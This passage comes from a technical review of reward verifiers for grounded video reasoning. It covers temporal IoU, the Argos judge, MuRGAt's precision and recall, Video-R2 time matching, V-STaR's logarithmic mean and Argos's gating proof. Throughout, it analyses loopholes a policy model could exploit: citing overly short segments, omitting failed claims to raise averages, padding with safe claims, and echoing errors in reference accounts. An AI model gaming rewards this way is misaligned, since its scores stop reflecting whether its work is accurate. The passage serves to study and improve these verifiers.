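Both checks gave lower scores on the video frames, which makes that difference fairly credible. On VAGUE, the judge's scores were slightly higher for GPT-4o, but the detector's were five points higher for Qwen. The judge, GPT-5.2, may be biased towards GPT-4o because both come from OpenAI, but the two checks also measure different things. The detector tests only whether a named object is somewhere in the picture. It would pass "bowl" and "apron" without testing whether the apron is green or who is holding the bowl. Its percentages could also be too high or too low, given how often Grounding DINO boxes absent objects and misses real ones.

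### Giving the judge text instead of the frame

A verifier can also check reasoning against a written account of the image instead of the image itself. *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a video model. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B received each video with its question and correct answer, and wrote down the visual details that supported the answer. During training, a text-only judge, Llama-3.1-70B, compared this account with the video model's reasoning. If the reasoning used facts from the account, the judge returned 1, and the reward for a correct answer increased by 0.3. This takes much less computation than a visual check, because the same account can be used for every response to a question.

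Suppose the account reads "The cook holds a red bowl and tips diced tomatoes into a pan of onions." The score should be 1 because the cooking response mentions the tomatoes. It would still be 1 if the account also included the invented spoon, the green apron and a dog asleep on the counter, because one relevant fact is enough. Moving the red bowl from frame 20 to frame 5 wouldn't change the score either, since the account gives no times.

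The judge also can't detect mistakes in the account. If the account wrongly describes the bowl as yellow, a response that makes the same mistake can earn the bonus. This is a realistic risk because the policy model is a smaller version of the model that wrote the accounts. Luo, Xue and colleagues argue that mistakes in the account do little harm, because a response that doesn't match it only misses the bonus, but this argument doesn't apply to responses that repeat the mistake.

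Writing the account from a known answer adds another risk, since the model may supply whatever would justify that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which object a person will take next. The account says that the person removes both shoes, then suggests that the next step could be to put on "the other shoe". The judge receives this guess about the future as visual evidence. Accounts written for a specific question gave better results than general captions on nine of ten benchmarks, but the gains were only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Better question answering is also weak evidence that the accounts are accurate.

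A text-only judge can be stricter than this. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches each claim in a caption with at most one reference claim, so an invented spoon would remain unmatched, as would a real spoon that the reference left out. *How Should We Rerank Multi-Constraint Video Search?* (2026) includes a text-only check that returns "unclear" when a description of the video neither confirms nor contradicts a detail. It also describes a check on the frames themselves that is closer to what a frame citation needs, in which the judge lists the frames that show each detail.

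### Strictness, scope and independence

The table shows how each method should treat the hard cases if its judge follows the instructions and perceives everything correctly:

| Description | Tan and colleagues (Argos) | Uppaal and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Luo, Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true details and one false | 0 | Unfaithful | 0.8 | 1 if the account includes a true one |
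| "A person is in a room" | 1 | Faithful | 1 | Probably 0 |
| A label too small to read | 0 | Neither definition fits | Left out | Depends on the account |
| The red bowl, cited to frame 30 instead of 20 | 0 | Time not tested | Time not tested | Time not tested |

Of the four verifiers, only Argos checks a frame citation, because its verdict depends on the cited frame. It skips sentences without a citation, which Uppaal and colleagues do check for still images. The text-only judge is the most lenient about false details, but it is the only one likely to reject an observation unrelated to the answer.

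None of the judges is fully independent. GLM-4.5V belongs to the model family that generated most of Argos's training examples, and the written accounts in *When Thinking Drifts* come from a model in the same family as the policy model. Claude 4 Sonnet is more independent of the Qwen-based models that Uppaal and colleagues tested, but it receives their full reasoning, which could bias its judgments. Grounding DINO, which tests the least, is the most independent check.

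Argos could check descriptions much better by splitting each one into atomic claims and having GLM-4.5V check each claim against the cited frame. "Uncertain" could be a separate verdict that earns no credit, since the cited frame should show the detail. The description of the cook would then score 0.8, and the separate verdicts would identify the apron as the problem. This would take about five requests instead of one, and a vague description such as "a person is in a room" would still get full marks.

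## Checking a claim about a stretch of video

A segment-level claim consists of a start, an end and a description of what happens between them. In the cooking response, the claim is that the cook adds diced tomatoes to the pan from frame 21 to frame 27. A verifier has to check whether this happens in those frames, and whether it starts at frame 21 and ends at frame 27.

If an annotator has marked the true start and end, temporal intersection over union (temporal IoU) measures how closely the cited segment matches them. It works like the IoU of two boxes, but counts frames instead of pixels.

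Suppose the tomatoes go in during frames 21 to 27, seven frames in all:

| Cited frames | Error | Frames shared | Frames covered | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 27 | None | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 23 to 25 | Too short | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 15 to 33 | Too long | 7 | 19 | 0.37 |
| 24 to 30 | Three frames late | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 28 to 34 | Misses the event | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The short, long and late segments get similar scores, but only the long one shows the whole event.

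A model can also find the right event and still get a low IoU. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (2026) distinguishes models that cite the wrong part of the video from models that find the event but misplace its start or end, and shows a case of the second kind with an IoU of only 0.21. Some events have no clear start or end. One annotator might mark the start at frame 19, when the cook lifts the bowl, and another at frame 21, when the first piece of tomato falls. The IoU between their segments would be 0.78.

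Models also misplace the start and end of an event for reasons that have little to do with what they detect. *Towards Mitigating Modality Bias in Vision-Language Models for Temporal Action Localization* (2026) found that models favour round numbers. A policy model that rounded the tomato segment to "frame 20 to frame 30" would score 0.64. In *CAVE* (2026), a model gave the wrong times for roughly 22% to 33% of examples even though its internal responses to the video were strong at both the start and end of the event. The paper concludes that rewarding overlap alone doesn't teach a model to turn what it detects into accurate timestamps.

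### The segment test in Argos

Argos has no reference times. It sends the description and the frames between the cited start and end, in order, to a judge model, GLM-4.5V, which returns 1 or 0.

Under the prompt, the judge should check that the necessary objects are present, the action is visible, and the frames show a plausible progression from setup to outcome. In the tomato example, the judge should look for pieces moving from the bowl into the pan. The action must also "substantially occur" within the cited span. The judge should tolerate a small timing error but penalise a clear mismatch, and should reject a description that any clear frame contradicts.

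The judge cannot fully follow these instructions using the frames alone. It must assume that the frames match the cited times and ignore anything outside them, but it must also check whether the action starts and ends where the segment does. The frames can show the start or end of the action only if it falls inside the segment.

For frames 15 to 33, the judge gets six frames from before the tomatoes go in and six from after, which show that the segment is too long. Frames 23 to 25 all show tomatoes going in, but nothing in them shows that this began in frame 21 or continued to frame 27, so the claim should pass. Frames 24 to 30 show that the action stops before the segment ends, but not that it started before the segment did. Four of these seven frames show the action, so the verdict depends on how the judge interprets "substantially".

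The first frame sometimes contains a clue that the action started earlier. If tomatoes are already in the pan in frame 23, some must have gone in before then. But many actions leave no such trace. Three frames from the middle of a minute of stirring can look just like a complete three-second stir.

This gives a policy model an incentive to cite short segments when it is uncertain about the start or end. Two frames from the middle of the event should pass, although their IoU with it is 0.29. Open-ended claims have the opposite problem, because a true claim could fail if the judge receives everything up to the end of the video. Tan and colleagues don't explain which frames the judge receives for a citation such as "frame 25 onwards".

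A verifier could reduce the problem by adding a few frames from before and after the cited ones and marking which frames the response cited. For the tomatoes, three extra frames on each side would show both edges. This assumes that the judge can use the extra frames, and some evidence suggests that current models are bad at this.

In *TempCloze*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models the beginning and end of a video and asked which of four clips belonged in between. When the wrong clips came from other parts of the video, proprietary models averaged 70.7% accuracy. When the wrong clips were shifted or lengthened versions of the right one, they averaged 48.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model reached 76.9%, while people scored 98% on a sample of 100 videos. Of the shifted and lengthened clips, models most often mistakenly chose the one that was too long.

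A judge might therefore accept a segment that the frames show is too long. The comparison is loose, because choosing between clips is harder than checking one description. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a smaller model from the same family as Argos's judge, GLM-4.5V, scored only 14.7% on the shifted and lengthened clips. But it also scored below chance when the wrong clips showed different content, so it probably couldn't handle the format, and its score is weak evidence of how GLM-4.5V would do.

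Models can also cite a segment that misses the event completely, rather than just misplacing its edges. When *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) tested models on finding events in videos, this happened in 40% to 47% of the answers they gave without a reasoning stage. Argos's judge should catch many such errors, because the cited frames don't show the event.

### Actions between the frames

Many actions are recognisable only from several frames. *REZE* (2026), a method for finding events in video, scores three-second clips of six frames because a single frame doesn't show whether someone is picking up a cup or putting it down. The judge also has to use the order of the frames, or it could accept "the cook adds tomatoes" for a segment in which the cook scoops them out.

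Models often ignore the order of a video's frames. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that models' expectations about how events usually unfold can override what the frames show, so a model may describe a reversed video as playing forward. When the researchers added anomalies to ordinary videos, models handled temporal ones, such as shuffled frames, worse than spatial ones, such as an inserted object, and this gap remained in larger models. Smaller models do badly even on short sequences. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), people correctly judged whether two frames had been swapped 83.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These studies don't establish how well GLM-4.5V does, but they give reason to doubt that a judge checks an action's progress just because the prompt tells it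 to.

Even a perfect judge can't check an action that happens between frames. In a ten-minute video, Argos's frames are about 19 seconds apart, so a seven-second event has only a 37% chance of appearing in a frame. If it does appear, the judge receives a single still and can't check any progression. The prompt also describes the frames as evenly spaced without giving the interval, so the judge can't directly tell whether seven frames cover seven seconds or nearly two minutes.

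Sampling more frames helps, but events in long videos can still fall between them. *Temporal Weight Surgery* sampled 448 frames per video, yet 5.9% of its 1,215 test events contained no sampled frame. In videos of 30 minutes or more, the share was 13.3%. The models' average IoU on events that fell between frames was only 0.01 to 0.02.

Sampled frames can miss fast actions even in short videos. At one frame per second, an action that takes half a second, such as adding a pinch of salt, has a 50% chance of not appearing in any frame.

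A verifier could take extra frames from the cited stretch, which is usually short enough that this takes little compute. The judge would then check the claim against the video itself, not just the frames the policy model received. A lucky guess about something between those frames could pass. SER's time weight discourages such guesses by giving less credit for times far from any of those frames. But extra frames are clearly better for finding out whether the citation is accurate.

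### Support and necessity in MuRGAt

Argos treats the start and end of a cited segment as part of the claim, while MuRGAt uses them only to locate the evidence. In MuRGAt, citing frames 21 to 27 for "the cook adds diced tomatoes to the pan" means that those frames show the action, not that it lasts exactly seven frames.

MuRGAt's third stage asks two questions about each atomic fact. Recall measures support, which is whether all the cited segments together are enough to establish the fact. Precision measures necessity, which is whether each segment is needed. If $A$ is the set of atomic facts and $C_a$ the set of citations for fact $a$, then

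$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[C_a \text{ supports } a]$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[c \text{ is relevant to } a]}{\sum_{a \in A}|C_a|}$$

The harmonic mean of the two is the citation-quality score, which MuRGAt then multiplies by coverage.

For the tomatoes, the exact, short, long and late segments should all get full marks on both tests, because each contains frames in which the tomatoes go in and each is the only citation for the fact. So would a citation of the whole video. Wan and colleagues intend precision to penalise citations that are too broad, but the formula counts citations, not seconds, so extra footage within a single segment doesn't lower the score. If the response added an unnecessary second citation, such as frames 2 to 5 as well as frames 21 to 27, precision would fall to 0.5 and recall would stay at 1.

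A segment cited too short fails only if it cuts off evidence the fact needs. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini-3-Pro quoted a singer introducing a song and cited only the moment 0:06. The words take about a second and a half to say, so the citation didn't support the quotation. Gemini-2.5-Flash cited 0:06 to 0:07 for the same words and passed.

In the human version of the necessity test, annotators selected the segments that were strictly required to prove a fact. In the automated version, a model judges whether each segment supports the fact by itself. Suppose the fact is that the cook uses the same red bowl for the tomatoes and the garlic, and the response cites one segment for each. An annotator should select both segments because both are necessary, but a model that follows its instructions should reject both because neither proves the fact alone, making precision 0. If the fact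 is only that the tomatoes go in, and two segments each show this, the model should accept both although one would be enough.

Wan and colleagues tested how well models make these judgments on 917 human-labelled examples. Gemini-3-Pro had the best F1 score, 73.1, but the researchers chose Gemini-2.5-Flash for the finished pipeline because it scored almost as high, 72.9, and used less computation. Gemini-3-Flash reached at most 65.8, and two Qwen3-Omni models scored below 59. Gemini-2.5-Flash's precision and recall were both 72.9. If these are the usual measures for the verdict "supported", people had rejected about 27% of the citations that the model accepted.

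Human annotators agreed with each other 86.1% of the time, so unclear cases probably explain some of these errors, but not all. The researchers rechecked 50 of the pipeline's verdicts themselves and agreed with 47. All three disagreements involved ambiguous time boundaries, such as speech that ran across two cited segments. The 94% agreement can't be compared directly with the F1 of 73 because it also counts correct rejections. With only 50 cases, the true rate could also easily be in the mid-80s.

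### Matching a reference account in Video-R2

A verifier can also check timestamps without using any frames. In November 2025, *Video-R2* introduced the Temporal Alignment Reward, which compares the timestamped claims in a model's reasoning with those in a reference account of the same video. Before training, Gemini-2.5-Pro generated the reference accounts from the video, the question and the correct answer.

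A language model turns both texts into lists of times and short sentences. A predicted claim with time $t_i$ and sentence $u_i$ can match a reference claim with time $t_j$ and sentence $u_j$ if

$$|t_i - t_j| \le 2 \text{ seconds} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sim}(u_i, u_j) \ge 0.75$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the sentences' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Each reference claim can match only one predicted claim. If $m$ of the $n$ predicted claims find a match, the reward is

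$$\text{TAR} = g \cdot \frac{m}{n}$$

The factor $g$ is 1 if the reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the final answer and 0 otherwise. The answer doesn't have to be correct for $g$ to be 1, because a separate reward of equal weight covers correctness.

Suppose the reference account mentions the onions at 12 seconds and the tomatoes at 21 seconds. A response mentions the onions at 13 seconds, the red bowl at 20 and the tomatoes at 22. If the wording is close enough, two of the three claims match, the onions and the tomatoes, and the reward is 0.67. The claim about the bowl is true but counts as an error because it isn't in the account. True claims will often be counted as errors in this way, since the accounts used at this stage of training contain an average of only 2.2 timestamps. A response that mentioned only the tomatoes would get the full reward.

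Although the extraction step can return a range of times, the formula uses only one time per claim, so it can't measure how long an event lasts. The times in the accounts are usually within two seconds of the real event, and the two-second tolerance adds to that error, so a matching claim could be as much as four seconds off. That matters little for a minute of stirring, but many kitchen actions take less than four seconds. The similarity test can also fail because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. "The cook adds tomatoes to the pan" might well match "The cook removes tomatoes from the pan".

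The experiments provide only weak evidence that the reward improves timing. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks for the same model trained with different rewards. Consistency is the share of correct answers that agree with the reasoning:

| Training reward | Correct answers (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 52.3 | 76.8 |
| With time matching | 52.7 | 77.5 |
| With time matching and the factor $g$ | 53.0 | 81.6 |

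The accuracy gains are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them. Most of the consistency gain came from adding $g$, which rewards consistency directly.

The paper also reports that time matching raised a measure of visual reliance from 61.5 to 69.9. The 61.5 seems to be a mistake, because the model's averages on the two groups of benchmarks imply about 68, which would make the gain roughly 2 points. A language model assigns the visual reliance score from the reasoning alone, so it measures how much the text appears to rely on the video. None of the three measures tests whether the timestamps are accurate.

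The researchers also tried rewarding the share of reference claims that the response covered, which would discourage the model from mentioning only one safe event. Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.8%. They suggest this reward encouraged the model to produce too many timestamps.

### How the methods treat the same errors

The table applies each method to the five citations of the tomatoes. It assumes a capable judge that follows its instructions, and a reference account that puts the event at 21 seconds and is compared with the start of the cited segment:

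| Cited frames | Temporal IoU | Argos | MuRGAt | Reference account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 27 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass | Match |
| 23 to 25 | 0.43 | Pass | Pass | Match |
| 15 to 33 | 0.37 | Probably a fail | Pass | No match |
| 24 to 30 | 0.40 | Could go either way | Pass | No match |
| 28 to 34 | 0 | Fail | Fail | No match |

Of these methods, only temporal IoU penalises the short segment, but it is also the only one that needs a person to mark the start and end of each event. It doesn't check the description, so a response that cited frames 21 to 27 for "the cook adds diced peppers" would still have an IoU of 1 even though the description is wrong.

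Argos and MuRGAt need no reference, so they can check events that nobody annotated, but they depend on a judge that can follow an action across frames. MuRGAt can also check sound, and it is the only one of the four methods that tests whether several segments together establish a fact. Matching claims against an account of the video takes the least computation during training because no model processes the video again, but it rejects true claims that the account omits and accepts false claims that appear in it.

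## Averaging the scores of different kinds of claim

After the detector and the judge have checked every claim, the verifier has to combine the resulting zeros and ones into one number. For example, a longer response about the cooking video has eight points, two frame descriptions and one segment-level claim. Six of the points and one of the frame descriptions pass, and the segment-level claim fails.

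Argos averages the results within each category, then averages the category means:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{6}{8} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0}{1}\right) = 0.417$$

A pooled average, which treats all eleven claims alike, would be 7/11, or 0.636. It differs from the category average because the category average gives a claim less weight when the response contains more claims of the same kind. Each of the eight points counts for 1/24 of the score, each of the two frame descriptions for 1/6, and the one segment-level claim for 1/3, as much as all eight points together.

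This three-category rule comes from the supplement to Tan and colleagues' paper and matches the three lists that GPT-4o extracts. The main text describes only two sets, one for events and one for observations in single frames, and averages their two means. It defines every single-frame observation as having coordinates, so a description such as "the cook is holding a red bowl" fits neither set. The example would score 0.35 if frame descriptions were grouped with the points and 0.375 if they were left out. The supplement is more detailed and includes the prompts, so it is probably closer to what the researchers ran.

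### What the category average protects against

The category average limits how much a policy model can gain by adding many easy points. If the response added eight more correct points, its pooled average would rise from 0.636 to 0.789, but its category average would rise only from 0.417 to 0.458. However many points it added, their category could never contribute more than a third of the score.

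Under the same rule, padding raises the score more in the small categories. One safe segment-level claim, such as "from frame 1 to frame 40 someone is cooking", would raise the category average by 0.167, to 0.583, but the pooled average by only 0.030, to 0.667.

Heavy weights on single claims also make the score noisier. If the graders independently got each claim wrong 10% of the time, the random error would have a standard deviation of 0.09 in the pooled average and 0.13 in the category average. The second figure is about the same as if five or six claims had been pooled instead of eleven.

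The segment-level claim arguably deserves extra weight here, because the question is about what the cook adds to the pan, and adding something is an event. But the rule assigns weights the same way whatever the question is. If the response had eight segment-level claims and a single point, the point would carry a third of the score, even if it marked something irrelevant to the question, such as the kitchen clock.

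### When a category is empty

Suppose the policy model had simply left out the segment-level claim that failed. GPT-4o's prompt tells it to return an empty list for a category with no claims, but Tan and colleagues don't specify how an empty list enters the average. The verifier could skip the category or count it as zero:

| Claims in the response | Empty categories skipped | Empty categories count as zero | Pooled average |
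|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Without the failed segment-level claim | 0.625 | 0.417 | 0.700 |
| Also without the failed frame description | 0.875 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Points only | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

If the verifier skips empty categories, deleting two false claims more than doubles the score. Deleting false claims should raise the score somewhat, because it makes the response more accurate, but this gain is too large. Skipping empty categories also discourages the model from attempting kinds of claim it finds hard. A model whose other categories average 0.625 raises its expected score by adding its first segment-level claim only if that claim has a better than 62.5% chance of passing. The pooled average has a similar break-even point, but a single claim changes it far less.

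Counting empty categories as zero reverses the incentive. Any segment-level claim with some chance of passing is then worth adding, and a response to "What colour is the bowl?" would lose a third of its score for not describing an event. Skipping empty categories seems more likely in practice, because the mean of an empty list is undefined and a programmer would naturally leave it out. It might be better to decide from the question which kinds of claim a response needs, and to count an empty category as zero only if it is one of those. Argos's planner already receives the question, so it could make that decision.

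### Products and harmonic means

An average lets a high score in one category make up for a low score in another, which multiplying the scores prevents. Xia and colleagues multiply only within a claim, combining relevance and box quality in what they call a "soft logical AND", and then average over claims. Multiplying across Argos's categories would be much harsher, because the single failed segment-level claim would reduce the example's score to zero.

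A product can also have odd effects if one of its factors measures something other than accuracy. *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning Through Test-Time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) scores generated views of a scene by having a model make claims about each view and a judge check them. The score is the share of claims that the judge supports, multiplied by its average confidence over all the claims, including those it rejects. A view therefore scores higher when the judge is more confident that some of the claims about it are wrong. For example, if the judge supports two of four claims with a confidence of 0.9 and rejects the other two with a confidence of 0.5, the view scores 0.35. If it rejects them with a confidence of 0.9, the view scores 0.45.

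MuRGAt uses both a product and a harmonic mean. With $P$ for precision (the share of citations that are relevant) and $R$ for recall (the share of facts that their citations fully support), the score is

$$\text{MuRGAt score} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If the citations support every fact but only one citation in five is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.33, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.60. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), which trains a model to cite boxes, uses the ordinary mean of a precision and a recall based on overlap, so its reward penalizes surplus boxes less.

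Wan and colleagues multiply by coverage to penalise models that cite sources for a few facts and leave most of the response without citations. To compare this with the other rules, treat each of the eleven claims as a sentence with one fact and one citation. Precision and recall are then both 7/11 and coverage is 1, so the MuRGAt score equals the pooled average, 0.636. The policy model could change the response in three ways:

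| Change | Coverage | Citation quality | MuRGAt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the citation from the failed claim | 10/11 | 7/10 | 0.636 |
| Remove the failed claim entirely | 1 | 7/10 | 0.700 |
| Remove the citation from a correct claim | 10/11 | 6/10 | 0.545 |

In this simple case, the product gives a checkable sentence the same score whether its citation is missing or bad. That closes the loophole that Argos leaves for statements without citations, but leaving out the whole statement still raises the score.

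The order of multiplying and averaging also affects the score. On WorldSense, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct averaged 55.1% for coverage and 35.4 for citation quality, based on human annotators' labels. Multiplying these gives 19.5, but the published score is 27.3, presumably because Wan and colleagues calculated a score for each response and then averaged. This method gives a higher score to a model that cites thoroughly and accurately in half its responses and barely at all in the rest than to a model with the same averages but consistent responses.

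### V-STaR's logarithmic mean

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *V-STaR*, combine three results for a whole benchmark: the share of correct answers, the average overlap in time and the average overlap of boxes. They report the ordinary mean but consider it too sensitive to extreme values. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, becomes zero if any of the three is zero. They therefore propose what they call a logarithmic geometric mean:

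$$\text{LGM} = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \ln(1 - x_k + \epsilon)$$

Here $x_k$ is one of the three results, from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Cheng and colleagues multiply the total by 100 to make it easier to read. They calculate both means for each of V-STaR's two question orders and average the results.

Despite its name, this measure behaves very differently from a geometric mean, because it takes logarithms of the shortfalls, $1 - x_k$, and not of the results themselves. Each time a model halves one of its shortfalls, it gains 23 points. Going from 0% to 50% correct answers is worth the same as going from 98% to 99%. The table applies the measures to three invented sets of category scores, all with the same ordinary mean:

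| Three category scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | LGM × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.417, 0.417, 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 53.9 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0 (the example) | 0.417 | 0 | 69.3 |
| 0.95, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 110.7 |

The geometric mean is highest for the even scores. The LGM is lowest for them and gives the most credit to a model that is nearly perfect at one thing and poor at the rest.

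This affects how models rank. *Supplementary Materials for V-STaR* gives results for short videos with the time asked before the location. Video-CCAM answered 63.5% of questions correctly, but its overlap in time was only 1.6% and it produced no boxes in a readable format. Video-LLaMA3 answered 40.5% correctly, with an overlap of 24.3% in time and 1.0% for boxes. Video-LLaMA3 was slightly ahead on the ordinary mean, 21.9 to 21.7, but Video-CCAM was well ahead on the LGM, 34.1 to 26.9. The benchmark is meant to test whether models can identify when and where something happened, yet the LGM favours the model that did worse on both.

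The LGM can be high even when only one of its three components is strong. A model with 99% correct answers and no overlap would score 154, more than the 139 for a model with 75% on everything. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) adopts the measure and wrongly describes it as high only when all three components are strong. Its advice to read the LGM alongside its components is sound, since the components are more informative.

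The LGM also has no upper limit, as *MeSD* points out. It would be unusable as a grounding score for single responses, where a category often scores exactly 1. A response with category scores of 1, 0 and 0 would get an LGM of 230 if $\epsilon$ were 0.001 and 461 if it were 0.000001.

### The gate and the weights

Argos combines the grounding score with the score for the final answer and, where the planner has selected it, the score for reasoning quality. If $A$ is the answer score, $G$ the grounding score and $Q$ the reasoning score, the final reward is

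$$R = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A < \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A A + w_G G + w_Q Q}{w_A + w_G + w_Q} & \text{if } A \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Tan and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 1 and the weights to 1 for the answer, 1 for grounding and 0.1 for reasoning. Since the answer score is always 0 or 1, a wrong answer gets 0 overall and a correct one gets the weighted average. Microsoft Research describes this as a method that "dynamically adjusts the importance of different scores", but the only adjustment is that grounding and reasoning don't count when the answer is wrong.

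Suppose the example's final answer is correct and its reasoning score is 0.8. Its reward is then

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.417 + 0.1 \times 0.8}{2.1} = 0.713$$

If the segment-level claim had passed, the reward would have been 0.871, so that one verdict from the judge changes the reward by 0.159. Changing the reasoning score from 0 to 1 moves the reward by only 0.048. Leaving out the failed claim would raise the reward to 0.812 if the verifier skips empty categories.

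Some other methods have no gate. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* adds equally weighted rewards for the answer, the format and the boxes. SER also uses a sum, with weights of 2 for the answer, 1 for the format and 0.5 for the judge's score in its best version. The table gives each reward as a share of the maximum, assuming a correct format and a reasoning score of 1:

| Answer and citations | Argos | *Traceable Evidence* | SER |
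|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, perfect citations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct answer, all citations wrong | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Wrong answer, perfect citations | 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Wrong answer, all citations wrong | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Without a gate, accurate citations in *Traceable Evidence* can fully make up for a wrong answer. But on a question that the policy model always gets wrong, the gate gives every response in the group 0, so the model learns nothing about which of its citations were better.

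Responses without any citations are a more serious gap. In an example in the main text of the Argos paper, the verifier calls the grounding tools only when a response refers to points or video segments. If the average then covers only the scores that the verifier calculated, a correct answer with no citations and a reasoning score of 0.8 gets 1.08/1.1, or 0.98, well above the 0.713 for the response that cited eleven things and got seven right. If the missing grounding score counts as 0, the uncited answer gets 0.51. The planner's default instructions, in the supplement, call for a grounding function whenever there is an image or video, which would fit the lower figure. Tan and colleagues don't make clear how they treat a missing grounding score, although this decides whether the reward encourages citing at all.

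Argos discarded a first-stage training example if its best response scored below 0.7. If that score used the same formula and weights, a correct answer with a reasoning score of 0.8 needed a grounding score of only 0.39 to pass, so the example above would have passed despite its false segment-level claim.

### The proof that noisy scores add up

Tan and colleagues accept that each of their scores is unreliable, but offer a proof that several unreliable scores together still favour better responses. Similarly, if three people guess a weight and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of their guesses tends to be closer to the true weight than a single guess.

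The proof supposes that every response has $m$ true scores, such as how accurate its citations really are. The verifier observes only estimates:

$$\hat{R}_i(a) = f(R_i(a)) + \varepsilon_i(a)$$

Here $R_i(a)$ is the true score of response $a$ on measure $i$, $f$ is some increasing function, and $\varepsilon_i(a)$ is the error. The errors must be independent of each other and have the same average for every response. Large errors must also be at least as rare as in a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the noise parameter $\sigma$.

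One response dominates another if it is better on every true score by at least some margin. Let $\delta_f$ be the smallest gap that this margin produces after $f$ is applied. The chance that the worse response nevertheless gets an equal or higher weighted total is then at most

$$\exp\left(-m \left(\frac{w_{\min}}{w_{\max}}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\delta_f}{2\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

where $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights. The true gap between the two totals grows in proportion to the number of scores, while the typical size of the combined error grows only with its square root. More scores should therefore make mistakes in the ranking rarer.

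The paper doesn't put its own weights into this formula. They are 1, 1 and 0.1, so the squared ratio of the smallest to the largest is 0.01. For scores between 0 and 1, a noise parameter of 0.5 is always large enough. Even with the largest possible gap, where one response deserves 1 on everything and the other 0, the limit is

$$\exp(-3 \times 0.01 \times 1) = 0.97$$

The theorem thus guarantees only that Argos will rank the worse response equal or higher no more than 97% of the time. Tossing a coin would do better than that. The real error rate is surely much lower, since this is an upper limit and not an estimate, but the proof gives almost no reason to think so. The table shows the limit for other weights and for a more realistic gap:

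| Scores and weights | Limit, gap of 1 | Limit, gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Argos's three (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Answer and grounding only (1, 1) | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Three equal weights | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Argos's three, with a tighter calculation | 0.11 | 0.82 |

Removing the reasoning score makes the guarantee much stronger, which is the opposite of what the theorem is meant to show. This happens because the proof gives every score the smallest weight when it adds up the gap and the largest weight when it adds up the noise. The last row uses each score's actual weight in both sums. This recovers most of the lost strength for the largest gap, but the limit of 0.82 for a gap of 0.3 is still weak. With more accurate graders, at a noise parameter of 0.1, the tighter calculation lowers that limit to below 1%.

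These figures also depend on the two assumptions about errors, and neither fits Argos well. The figures allow the true scores to be correlated but not the errors, and graders that share a model or a training set are likely to share mistakes. In the extreme case, where all the equally weighted scores have the same error, the limit for the largest gap stays at 0.37 however many scores there are.

The assumption of equal average error is at least as doubtful. The proof needs it so that the graders' overscoring cancels out when two responses are compared. But a detector is more likely to accept some false claims than others, as with the metal tongs it mistakes for a wooden spoon. A response that mentions the spoon then scores too high relative to one that doesn't, and adding more scores with the same bias would not correct this.

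The theorem's definition of an optimal response is also weak. A response counts as optimal if no other response beats it on every score by the margin. No response can beat a correct answer on the answer score, so when the answer is one of the scores, every response with a correct answer counts as optimal, even if all its citations are false.

The final step of the proof contains an error. The proof shows that the response with the highest total is unlikely to be dominated by another in its group, then treats it as undominated by any possible response, and therefore optimal. Suppose there are two scores with equal weights and no noise. One response in the group has true scores of 1 and 0, and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The policy model could also write a response with 0.9 and 0.9, but almost never does. The response with 1 and 0 is optimal because nothing beats it on the first score. The response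 with 0.6 and 0.6 wins because it has the higher total, but it isn't optimal, because the response with 0.9 and 0.9 dominates it. If the model writes the two common responses equally often, the theorem implies that more than 99% of groups of ten have an optimal winner, but the winner would not be optimal in nearly every such group.

Tan and colleagues extend the result to the gate, but only for responses whose expected answer score exceeds the threshold by some positive amount. They set the threshold to 1, the highest possible score, so no response qualifies and the guaranteed probability is zero. A threshold of 0.5 would produce exactly the same rewards and satisfy the condition, but with a noise parameter of 0.5 the theorem would still guarantee nothing. The gate doesn't need a theorem for multiple-choice questions, however, because a program compares the answer with the reference and hardly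 ever errs.

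## How far the graders agree with people, and where they err

Argos's proof assumes that the errors detectors and judges make are of a certain size. Measuring those errors requires having people grade the same claims and comparing their grades with the automated ones.

### Three measures of agreement

Accuracy on single claims is the share of verdicts that match a person's verdict.

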